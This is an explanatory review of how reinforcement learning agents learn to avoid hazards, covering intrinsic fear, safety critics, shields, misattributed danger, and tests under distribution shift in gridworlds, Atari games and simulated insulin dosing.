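Results depend on the fear radius, the number of states before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 failed in some runs because 5 moves before the pole fell, it was already too late to save it. The researchers settled on 20. Intrinsic fear also raised scores in the three Atari games they tried, but in Seaquest the agent still died about as often as before.

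A wide radius makes it easier for the fear network to associate danger with the wrong thing. Every state in the danger store has the same label, so the network can learn to treat anything in view during the 20 steps before a fall as a sign of danger, including objects that the agent only passed on the way.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger store makes such signs seem more predictive of danger than they are. Suppose that one state in a thousand is dangerous, and that a red lamp is visible in all the dangerous states and 1% of the safe ones. When the agent sees a lamp, it is in danger about 9% of the time. But in the batches, 99% of the states with a lamp are dangerous, so a network that relies on the lamp will output about 0.99.

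Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, fear lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in states the network fears. The possible loss is small if the network fears only places that the best policy avoids. If it fears lamps and there are lamps along the best route, ε is large and so is the possible loss.

### A critic that blocks risky actions

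A large enough reward can still outweigh intrinsic fear. A safety critic can rule an action out altogether. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one on an easier task, in a setting where failures are tolerable, then use it to restrain the agent while it learns a harder task. The critic scores each action *a* in a state *s*:

- If *s* is already unsafe, the score is 1.
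- Otherwise, the score is γ times the expected score of the next state and action, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

With γ at 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure on the next step scores 0.9, and one that leads to it in three steps scores 0.73. The agent can choose only among actions that score below a threshold. If no action does, it takes the one with the lowest score. In a task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, a threshold of 0.05 made the agent go the long way round, while a threshold of 0.2 let it cross.

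The critic greatly reduced accidents during learning. The agent fell into the lava in 1% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic.

A safety critic can attribute harm to the wrong action as well as the wrong object. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, so it often follows a careful step with a reckless one and falls. A critic trained on this experience may rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on experience from policies that it restrains, so that safe behaviour usually follows a safe step. Some excess caution remained in a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube. The restrained agent dropped the cube least often of all the methods tested, but an unrestrained agent turned it better.

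The critic may also rely on anything that accompanied failure in the first phase. If a robot has fallen only on shiny floors, its critic may block fast steps on every shiny floor, and random exploration won't reveal the mistake, because the critic also blocks fast steps chosen at random. The mathematical guarantee Srinivasan and colleagues give for their method assumes that the first phase covers every state and action the agent will meet in the second.

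Grbic and Risi keep knowledge of danger even more separate. They use simulated evolution to produce an "instinct" network that can override the agent's movements near a hazard. This network doesn't change while the agent learns its task, so the agent can't forget a hazard or unlearn a false alarm. The network received the agent's coordinates as well as readings of its distance to nearby hazards, and the hazards were in the same places in every task. Either input was therefore enough to avoid them, but coordinates would be useless if the hazards moved.

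### Why the evidence about harm runs out

All these methods need examples of harm, which are usually scarcer than examples of reward. The examples of harm also tend to come from one place or one kind of hazard. Five crashes in the same corridor share its lamp, floor and wall colour. If these features occur nowhere else, millions of safe steps in other places can't show that the features are harmless. An agent that has only run into saws has no experience of pits. As an agent gets better at avoiding a hazard, it also receives fewer new examples of harm from it.

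As a hypothetical example, suppose that every red tile an agent met early in training had a spike on it, so the agent learned a value of −10 for red tiles. It then moves to an area where red tiles have no spikes. Stepping on one earns 1 point, and going around it earns 0. The agent compares its learned value of −10 with 0 and goes around.

If the agent does step on a tile, a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way from the old value towards 1. After *n* visits:

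estimate = 1 − 11 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is −8.9 after one visit and about −2.8 after ten, and it doesn't rise above 0 until the 23rd. An agent that tries the tile in 1% of encounters needs about 2,300 encounters to correct the error and gives up nearly 2,300 points in the meantime, while an agent that never explores doesn't correct it at all. If the tile is three steps off the usual route and the agent has a 1% chance of taking each step, it needs about 23 million encounters.

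The opposite mistake is much easier to correct. Suppose the agent has learned a value of 1 for a tile that actually takes away 10 points. It steps on the tile at the first opportunity, and its estimate drops to −0.1. That is already below the value of going around, so if the agent survives, one visit is enough for it to learn to avoid the tile.

This calculation treats the tile's value as a separate entry that changes only when the agent visits the tile. In a network, all the estimates share weights, so training on other things can change the value of a tile the agent avoids. That might remove a mistaken fear, but it might equally remove a justified one, as it did on the hill.

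### Careful learners make the same mistake

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying something less often after a bad start is enough to cause this bias, even if the agent never avoids it completely. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect.

Suppose that an option's reward varies randomly around an average of 0. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive, but only once more if it is negative. After a first average of 1, the expected final average is 0.17, because the first two results are only two of twelve. After a first average of −1, it is −0.67, because they are two of only three. With a standard deviation of 1, the learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below the true value. Each learner averages its results correctly, so the bias comes entirely from stopping sooner when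 the first results are bad.

Mistakes about harm can persist even in an ideal learner that accounts for how little it has seen. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2015) describe a fox that digs up burrows. Finding a rabbit has a payoff of 1, and finding a badger has a payoff of −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one, and the fox doesn't know which kind it lives in. With these numbers, the best strategy is to keep digging until it has found two more badgers than rabbits, then stop permanently.

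After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in the good environment wrongly believe they are in the bad one, while only 0.2% of foxes in the bad environment make the opposite mistake. The 11.1% matches the one-in-nine chance that badgers will ever get two ahead in a good environment. A rule that made foxes more willing to dig would help some of the mistaken foxes in the good environment, but it would lower the average reward because foxes in the bad environment would dig up more badgers.

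In a second version, the fox can listen before it digs, and must learn how much noise indicates a badger. A fox that meets a badger after a moderate noise may avoid every burrow that sounds as loud or louder, so it has little chance to learn that moderate noises are mostly harmless. The difference between the two errors is smaller here (8.8% against 4.5%) because the sounds give the fox some information about the environment even when it doesn't dig.

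People can also attribute harm to the wrong feature when they learn only from what they approach. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) studied one such trap in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*. Participants decided whether to approach cartoon bees, which differed in their legs, wings and body pattern. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, for example two legs and a dotted body. Participants earned 1 point for approaching a safe bee, lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee.

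Some participants learned what each bee was whether or not they approached it, while others learned only if they approached. The researchers also varied the order of the first 24 bees. The table shows how many of the about 75 people in each group were judging the bees by a single feature at the end.

| Early bees | Feedback every time | Feedback only after approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.3% | 21.3% |
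| Order that made one feature seem to predict danger | 8% | 42.7% |
| All kinds of safe bee before the first dangerous one | 3.7% | 28.9% |

The misleading order had little effect when people always received feedback. But when they learned nothing about the bees they avoided, over two-fifths of them ended up with the wrong rule. Dots were one of the two features that together made a bee dangerous, but these people avoided every dotted bee and so missed a third of the safe ones. Showing all the safe kinds first worked no better than a random order, so a varied start may not be enough to prevent this mistake.

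More exploration seems to help agents learn. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better. But exploring loses points, and a robot that explores real hazards could suffer far greater losses.

### Two errors that a score can hide

An agent that avoids something harmless loses time or reward, but nothing dramatic happens to reveal the mistake. Failing to recognise a real hazard may do no harm until the agent runs into it.

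Because the second error can be so much worse, many false alarms are reasonable. In the version of the fox problem with sounds, a rabbit is worth 1 and a badger is worth −19. Digging at a single burrow is worthwhile only if the chance of a badger is below 5%, so a fox should usually leave a burrow that is 90% likely to contain a rabbit. A causally confused agent has misjudged the probability, but a cautious one may have judged it correctly and decided that the risk isn't worth taking.

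A total score can hide both errors. Suppose a level is worth 100 points and the agent loses 1 by going round a harmless tile. Its score of 99 will look fine. If it also fails to recognise a hazard that deducts 10 points but appears in only one in 10,000 levels, its average falls by a thousandth of a point. If the hazard never appears in training, the score doesn't change.

The apple experiment shows that a high score can hide many accidents. The ordinary agent ate all three apples, while a safer agent trained by Rahtz and colleagues averaged two. A developer who counted only apples would have preferred the ordinary agent, which had fallen more than 900 times. Counting accidents separately would reveal the falls, but accident counts can hide worse performance. The agent that seldom dropped its cube looks excellent by that measure, although it was worse at the task.

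Even together, the two measures can't distinguish an agent that avoids saws from one that avoids red lamps if every saw has a red lamp above it.

### Learning about danger from imagined situations

An agent may be able to learn about a hazard without encountering it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a program on examples of random behaviour until it can predict the result of each action. The program then generates imagined episodes, and a person labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and the agent then uses the predictions to plan its actions.

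The program chooses its questions in four ways. It looks for episodes where the networks disagree, episodes they rate very highly, episodes they rate very badly, and episodes unlike any the person has labelled. This could help with causal confusion. If one network attributes harm to the lamp and another attributes it to the saw, they will disagree about a scene with a lamp and no saw, so that scene is a good one to ask about. If they all attribute harm to the lamp, the search for badly rated episodes might still produce the scene, and the person could label it harmless. But a program trained only on scenes where lamps and saws appear together may be unable to generate a scene with just one of them.

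Reddy and colleagues tested the method in a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner of a map and a trap near the opposite corner. In training, the agent started near the goal. In two comparison methods, the questions covered only places the agent reached, so they rarely included the trap. In the test, the agent started near the trap and had to get round it. The comparison methods detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The new method detected 100% of the unsafe states, although its agent had visited none of them in training, and the agent never crashed.

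The researchers designed this task so that imagined states would be a clear advantage. The program could place the agent anywhere on the map, even in places it couldn't have reached by itself. Another program that knew the correct answers took the place of the person.

Rahtz and colleagues later used real people in the apple arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring it while trying not to fall. Contractors then spent another 10 hours rating imagined video clips, giving low ratings to moments close to the edge. This method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors caused all of them by mistake. When the researchers removed those falls from the data and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, because people had already marked the edge as dangerous.

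This works less well for hazards that have no near misses. A robot that holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it opens its hand. The method also requires people to recognise danger. If the people who label the scenes think the lamp is the hazard, the agent will learn their mistake.

### Learned hazards and written rules

A designer can also write safety rules, such as a speed limit, a forbidden area or a minimum distance from people. Grbic and Risi describe an earlier system called a "shield", which checks the agent's actions against written constraints and corrects any that would break them. Such rules work before the first accident, and further training can't erase them. They are probably the better choice when people understand the hazard, a sensor can measure it directly and even one accident would be unacceptable, as with a battery that could overheat.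 People can also read and correct a written rule, whereas a fear network is hard to inspect.

Written rules work less well when many different situations lead to the same harm. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell that a robot has fallen, but hard to specify in advance what will make it fall. In both intrinsic fear and the safety critic, a person therefore writes a rule that recognises the harm after it happens, and a network learns what tends to come before it.

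A written rule can also be based on a spurious feature. Suppose a warehouse marks every open drop with yellow tape, and a designer forbids the robot to cross yellow tape. The rule works until someone moves the tape or leaves a new drop unmarked. A better rule would keep the robot a metre away from any edge, since the drop causes the harm. But the robot then has to detect edges, and a detector trained on pictures of the same warehouse may have learned to look for the tape.

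## Tests of hazard avoidance after conditions change

A robot that won't cross yellow tape never falls in a warehouse where tape marks every drop. The lack of falls doesn't show whether the robot has learned about drops, tape, or only which parts of the floor to use. To find out, researchers train an agent, stop its learning, and then change something about the danger: its position, appearance or behaviour, whether it is present, or the person or machine it can harm.

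An agent's failure on these tests can have several causes. The agent may have attributed the harm to the wrong feature, in which case it should still act skilfully but avoid the wrong thing. It may have lost its competence, in which case it would do badly even where nothing is dangerous. Or its training may not have covered anything like the new situation, so it has no settled response. These causes overlap, because an agent usually settles on a wrong feature only when its training left out the situations that would have corrected it. But they need different fixes, and most tests so far can't distinguish between them.

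### A bridge that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small "lava world" in which an agent must get past a lake of lava to reach a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The map was the same throughout training, but in the test the bridge over the lava was one cell higher or lower.

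The researchers trained two kinds of agent for a million steps: Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and A2C, an actor-critic method. On the changed maps they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. An agent that crossed safely in 10 steps would have scored about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps loses 100 points without touching lava, so these averages don't show how often the agents fell in.

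Running into the lava could mean that an agent was repeating a memorised route, while getting stuck against a wall looks more like lost competence. The training explains both failures. The agents received the map as a table of numbers, one for each cell, and their networks had separate weights for each cell. The cells around the bridge held the same terrain in every training episode, so the agents had no chance to learn what different terrain there would mean. This lack of variation accounts for the result, so there is little reason to say that the agents attributed the harm to the wrong feature.

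Passing the test would also have been ambiguous. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that could succeed. One senses the lava and steers around it. The other takes the route that stays farthest from the lava on the training map, which may still be safe if the lava moves a little. The second policy doesn't respond to the lava, so it would fail after a larger shift.

### Training on many layouts

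*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training on a greater variety of layouts was enough for agents to avoid hazards in new ones. Each layout was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for touching the lava, and got nothing if it ran out of time. The researchers counted touching the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. They varied the number of training layouts, then gave each agent one attempt at each of a set of new layouts from the same generator.

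Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still walked into lava on new ones. Ordinary DQN did so even after training on 1,000 layouts. If the agent, the lava and the goal can start in any three different cells of the 25-cell grid, there are 13,800 possible layouts, and each cell would have held the lava in about 40 of the 1,000 training layouts. The agent would therefore have met lava all over the grid, but not in every combination with the goal and its own starting position.

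Causal confusion is an unlikely explanation here, because the generator placed the lava at random and no other feature reliably appeared with it. Kenton and colleagues trained nine networks from different random starts and averaged their value estimates, which significantly reduced catastrophes. In one test layout, one of the nine networks would have moved the agent into the lava, but using the average would have kept it out. The improvement is further evidence against causal confusion, because averaging cancels mistakes that differ between networks but not a mistake they all share, such as avoiding lamps instead of saws.

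The researchers also trained a "blocker", which resembles a safety critic but looks only one step ahead. If it blocked every action, the episode ended. The blocker reduced catastrophes too, but with more than 100 training layouts, agents using it solved fewer new layouts than ordinary DQN. Kenton and colleagues think it may have raised too many false alarms.

In a harder test, the researchers simplified CoinRun so that lava was the only hazard, and trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Neither letting the five vote nor averaging their policies significantly reduced the number of falls. The researchers suspect that timing is the reason. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later, unable to change course in mid-air.

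They then checked whether the five critics could at least predict a fall, so that the agent could call a person for help. The warning signal combined the critics' average estimate with how much they disagreed. Disagreement helped most for agents trained on only 10 levels and for predicting a fall one step ahead. A warning that late is of little use, though, because the agent is already in the air.

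### Measuring obstacles instead of learning them

An agent can also avoid hazards in new places without learning what a hazard is. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies this approach to a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby surfaces along 120 beams. Each time the policy outputs a movement, a filter calculates whether the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision. The filter checks every beam at 20 future moments, then makes the smallest correction that keeps a safe stop possible. It runs both during and after training.

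In simulated environments it had not trained in, the robot's success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than one earlier method's and up to 61.4 points higher than another's. On two real courses, it succeeded 73.3% and 76.7% of the time.

This filter treats every surface that reflects the laser as an obstacle, whatever its colour and wherever it stands. It can't confuse a lamp with a saw, because nobody trained it to recognise danger. But the robot would probably stop for a hanging curtain, and a scanner that detects surfaces could miss a hole in the floor. The designers have decided in advance what counts as harmful, as they would with any written rule.

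The learned part of the system could still fail. When Cinun and Hu trained a policy without accurate information about how the filter would alter its commands, the success rate in a strongly changed environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. The robot had the same kind of protection in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the policy had learned to do with it. The success rate doesn't show whether the robot collided with something or stopped short of its goal in the failed runs.

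### Cars that turn black and cars that stop

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with several lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken sends it back and stops it from moving for a few seconds. Blüml and colleagues edited the game's memory to change how the cars looked and behaved. The table gives average scores for four agents that learned from pixels, for an agent that saw only plain shapes marking each object, and for people. C51 and M-DQN are variants of DQN.

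| Version | C51 | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Shapes only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 32 | 34 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 18 |
| All cars black | 18 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 33 | Not tested |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0.4 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 36 |
| "Stop all cars edge" | 34 | 40 | 39 | 11 | 0 | Not tested |
| One random car stopped | 22 | 24 | 21 | 22 | 19 | Not tested |

Painting the cars black lowered every pixel agent's score. They all kept much of their skill, since they still crossed the road many times and a random player never does. They may have learned to recognise cars partly by their shades, or the black cars may have been harder to see. The score of the agent that saw only shapes did not fall, which suggests that the traffic was no harder to get through.

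Another change of appearance affected agents very differently. In one variation of Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, the enemies look like pigs. With this change, PPO's score rose from 1,052 to 1,313, while the score of i-DQN, another DQN variant, fell from 666 to 70. An agent's sensitivity to how a hazard looks can therefore depend heavily on how the agent learned, although total scores don't show whether i-DQN ran into the pigs or failed in some other way.

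Stopping the cars should make Freeway easier, and human players' scores doubled. C51, however, never got across the road and scored 0. The agent that saw only shapes also scored 0, although it had handled black cars perfectly. PPO averaged about 8, but its results were erratic, with a confidence interval from 0 to 20.

An agent can score 0 for at least three reasons. First, it may have learned to wait whenever a car is in a certain position, because in ordinary play a car near the chicken's path is usually about to drive through it. If the car never leaves, the agent will wait forever. This would be a misattributed hazard, since the danger also depends on where the car is going. Second, the agent may repeatedly walk into a parked car. Third, it may stop acting sensibly because it has never seen a series of frames in which no car moves. The score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities,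 but a record of where the chicken spent its time would help.

In the variation named "stop all cars edge", which apparently leaves the cars at the edge of the screen, C51, M-DQN and PPO all did better than in the ordinary game. Motionless traffic therefore doesn't disable these agents in general, and their trouble seems to depend on where the motionless cars are. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern. It looked immune when all the cars stopped, but in this variation its score fell from 33 to 11. Running only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about which agents were robust.

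A single stopped car lowered every score to between 19 and 24. This result is harder to interpret because people didn't play that version, and a stopped car in the way might make crossing more difficult.

Some agents score higher when enemies stop moving. In the shooting game StarGunner, a variation with motionless flying enemies raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Motionless enemies are easier to hit, so an agent that keeps shooting will benefit regardless of what it has learned about danger.

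### Precautions that outlast the danger

A hazard can also disappear. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are destroyed. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them for long. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once the monsters are gone.

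The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them on 200-step episodes. The agents often destroyed every monster after the first 25 steps. Those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

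The short episodes did contain enough information to learn when shields are useful. The agents received points for eating apples but never for picking up a shield, and they lost points to monsters. A learner that worked out what caused each change in its score would conclude that shields matter only because of monsters and are useless in a grid without them.

But training on reward doesn't require that reasoning. Picking up shields prevented later losses, so training strengthened the habit. Suppose an agent's estimate of what a shield is worth has two parts:

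value of a shield = *a* + *b* × *m*

Here *m* is 1 if monsters remain and 0 if they don't. If each shield prevents the loss of one point, training with monsters present requires *a* + *b* = 1. The correct solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, but *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 fits just as well. An agent with the second pair would still value a shield at half an apple after the last monster had gone. As with the coin and the wall, one feature varied too little during training, in this case the presence of monsters. Training had already run for at least three billion steps, until performance stopped improving, so more of the same episodes would probably not have helped.

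The real agents collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would, but more than they should have. They were still competent, since they were good at getting the shields. Of all the tests here, this one gives the best evidence of a misattribution about harm, though an unusual one in which the agents treated a precaution as valuable in itself.

Even so, by the time the monsters were gone, the agents were also further into an episode than they had ever been in training, so either change could explain why they collected shields. An experimenter could separate the two by starting the 25-step agents in a grid with no monsters. If they collected shields from the first step, the length of the episode couldn't be the reason.

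Kangaroo looks like a similar test but turns out to be a weaker one. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her baby while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts, so that she could reach the baby safely:

| | With enemies | Without enemies |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 |
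| People | 460 | 2,431 |

The agents' scores collapsed, while people's rose more than fivefold. But punching monkeys also earns points, so the change removed a real source of reward along with the danger, much as the shooting restriction did in River Raid. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents as putting fighting ahead of the rescue. The result shows that the agents hadn't learned to pursue the baby or the fruit when nothing else was available, but it is weak evidence of what they treated as dangerous.

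The submarine game Seaquest has the same problem because its enemies are also both dangerous and worth points. With the enemies removed, PPO's score fell from 1,836 to 0, while the human score rose from 2,626 to 12,192. A better-controlled version of either test would keep the enemies on the screen and worth the same points, but make them harmless.

### When the dose stays the same and the patient changes

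In all these tests, the agent itself was in danger or could lose points. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Lamp and Feng study agents that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes, so mistakes would harm someone else. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose too high, and too much makes it dangerously low.

The researchers trained eight kinds of "safe" reinforcement learning agent, which are designed to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost, a measure of harm, below a set limit. Each policy trained on a single patient, so both expectations covered only that patient. The researchers then tested the policies on nine other patients, without further learning.

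The researchers measured the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and calculated a risk index that weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. The targets were more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight methods met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for unseen patients. PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that increases its penalty for harm when harm during training exceeds the limit, fell from 85.3% of the time in range to 75.2%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth method, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 36.7% of the time even for the training patients.

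For example, suppose one unit of insulin lowers the first patient's glucose by 30, and the agent learns to give three units when the reading is 200, bringing it down to 110. If a second patient is twice as sensitive, the same dose would bring the reading down to 20, which is dangerously low. The agent can't observe sensitivity directly, and training on only one patient gave it no evidence that sensitivity varies.

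Lack of coverage is the most natural explanation for the decline. But Kwon and colleagues also lengthened the episodes from one day in training to seven in the test, so some of the decline may come from small errors that built up over the week. Calling this a misattributed hazard would be misleading, because an agent could understand that insulin causes low glucose and still be wrong about how strong the effect is in a particular body. The agents also remained competent, keeping glucose in range about three-quarters of the time.

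### What a shield could restore

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that works only at test time and doesn't retrain the policy. It combines the policy's top-ranked doses with the possible meals and predicts the patient's glucose for each combination. If the predicted glucose drops below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes the policy less likely to choose that combination. If the patient's glucose is already below 60, the shield forces a snack and blocks insulin.

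The model has to make predictions for patients the policy has never treated, so it combines several learned patterns of glucose change in a different mixture for each person. It chooses the mixture that best fits some of the patient's own readings, so a highly sensitive patient gets different predictions from a less sensitive one. The policy still wrongly acts as if all patients respond alike, but the shield can correct some of the consequences.

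The table shows the percentage of time in range for unseen patients, before and after the researchers added the shield.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 80.8 → 85.5 | 81.5 → 95.1 | 74.9 → 80.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 77.5 → 85.6 | 78.8 → 93.0 | 77.3 → 81.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 76.9 → 82.7 | 77.2 → 81.4 | 72.7 → 73.4 |
| PCPO | 35.3 → 35.1 | 41.6 → 43.6 | 42.1 → 45.1 |

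By the published averages, 2 of the 24 combinations of method and patient group met both safety targets without the shield and 14 did with it, leaving 10 that still fell short. The shield chooses among the doses that the policy already favours, so it could do little for PCPO, whose favoured doses may all be bad. For patients without a pump, the shield sometimes made glucose swing more widely even as time in range increased.

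A simpler shield with fixed rules often gave worse results than no shield. It correctly detected high glucose but responded with so much insulin that the level fell too low. It then recommended food, which raised the level again.

Kwon and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the predictive shield. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, its model never overestimates future glucose by more than ε. If the shield allows only actions whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε, then real glucose will stay above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. With a threshold of 80, the margin ε is 10. The model's average error over two hours was only 2.8, but the rare large errors matter most here, and they are hard to infer from an average.

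The working shield is also looser than the one in the proof. It discourages risky actions without forbidding them, and it switches off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, where they had led to unnecessary snacks. The guarantee depends on the model staying accurate for the new patient, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong.

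### Crossing position, appearance and harm

Each of these tests changed either one thing or several things at once. A better design would test every combination of changes to the hazard's position, its appearance and whether it does harm.

Suppose every saw in training is red, spins and hangs in the left-hand corridor, and only a spinning saw can hurt the agent. An agent could avoid these saws by relying on their location, colour or spinning. The experimenter then tests the agent on all eight combinations of location (usual or new), colour (red or blue) and blade (spinning or still). In each test, the saw is on the shortest route, and a longer route goes around it. The table shows when three simple kinds of agent would take the longer route.

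| Place | Colour | Blade | Relies on place | Relies on colour | Relies on spinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Red | Spinning | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Usual | Red | Still | Detour | Detour | Straight on |
| Usual | Blue | Spinning | Detour | Straight on | Detour |
| Usual | Blue | Still | Detour | Straight on | Straight on |
| New | Red | Spinning | Straight on | Detour | Detour |
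| New | Red | Still | Straight on | Detour | Straight on |
| New | Blue | Spinning | Straight on | Straight on | Detour |
| New | Blue | Still | Straight on | Straight on | Straight on |

Training includes only the condition in the top row, where all three agents behave alike. Moving only the saw would expose the agent that relies on place, but the other two would both pass. Across the full set of conditions, each agent shows a different pattern of behavior. The full set also distinguishes false alarms, where an agent detours around a still blade, from missed hazards, where it walks into a spinning one.

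Real agents will probably use a mix of these cues, so the experimenter should measure how often each agent makes a detour. The effect of colour is the average detour rate in the four red conditions minus the average in the four blue ones, and the other effects are calculated the same way. With 100 attempts in each condition, every comparison is between two sets of 400 attempts, which gives a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. Testing all eight conditions also reveals whether an agent combines cues, for example by avoiding red saws only in the usual corridor. Averages over many agents could hide such patterns, because two agents with the same training may rely on different features, as the maze agents with red and green lines did.

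Two additions would help rule out the other explanations. The first is a set of levels with the same new corridors and paint but no saw. An agent that can't reach the goal there has lost its competence, so its behaviour near a saw is weak evidence of what it learned to avoid. The second is a group of agents with the same kind of network, trained on levels where place, colour and spinning vary independently. If they pass while the original agents follow the red paint, that kind of network can learn the task, and the correlation in training is the likely cause of the mistake. An agent whose choices follow no consistent pattern in any condition more likely never learned a rule that covers these conditions.

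The harm has to depend on something the agent can observe. If an experimenter secretly switched off the penalty for touching a saw, an agent that had stopped learning could not tell, so its detour would not be an attribution error. The design also separates only the features that the experimenter varies. An agent that avoids spinning saws might be avoiding anything that moves, and the experimenter could detect this only by including a harmless moving object, such as a fan.

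Much of this could be done in Freeway, where Blüml and colleagues can already recolour cars, stop them and change their positions. Combining the three changes would show, for example, whether an agent that waits for a parked car would also wait for a black one parked elsewhere in the lane. People should play every version too, because a car that blocks the only way across would stop them as well.

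## Trials of training methods that separate causes from correlates

Training can separate a cause from its correlates only if it adds information that the original training lacked. This information might come from situations where one occurs without the other, an expert who can be asked, or an assumption about which feature is the cause. Several remedies so far began with a person who already knew which feature misled the agent, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. Researchers have also tried methods that don't require this knowledge, with mixed success.

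### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Regret-based training is meant to find the rare levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy and train on them more often. Its mathematical guarantee assumes nearly perfect training, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested practical algorithms in three small grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze.

| World | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that random sampling needed |
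|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The ordinary method, random sampling, draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout training. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained with too small a share of these levels still did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy in the test. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish world.

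The adversary in regret-based training is a program with a limited store of levels. It draws new levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for the agent to practise on. At a share of 0.001%, a million sampled levels would include about ten distinguishing ones. Random sampling uses each one once, whereas the adversary can replay them for as long as the agent does badly on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

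In the corner world, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score in each level. The researchers could work this out for a small maze, but it would be much harder for most real tasks. As a practical alternative, they used the highest score the agent had achieved in that level. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse now always runs to an empty corner. If it has reached the cheese in that level before, its estimated regret is 1 and the adversary keeps the level. Otherwise, its best score is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0 and the adversary discards the level, even though the mouse still needs to train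 on it.

A similar problem arose with keys and chests. In levels with only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary didn't favour the distinguishing levels. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling, apparently because its greater flexibility made it follow the bad estimates further than the simpler method did.

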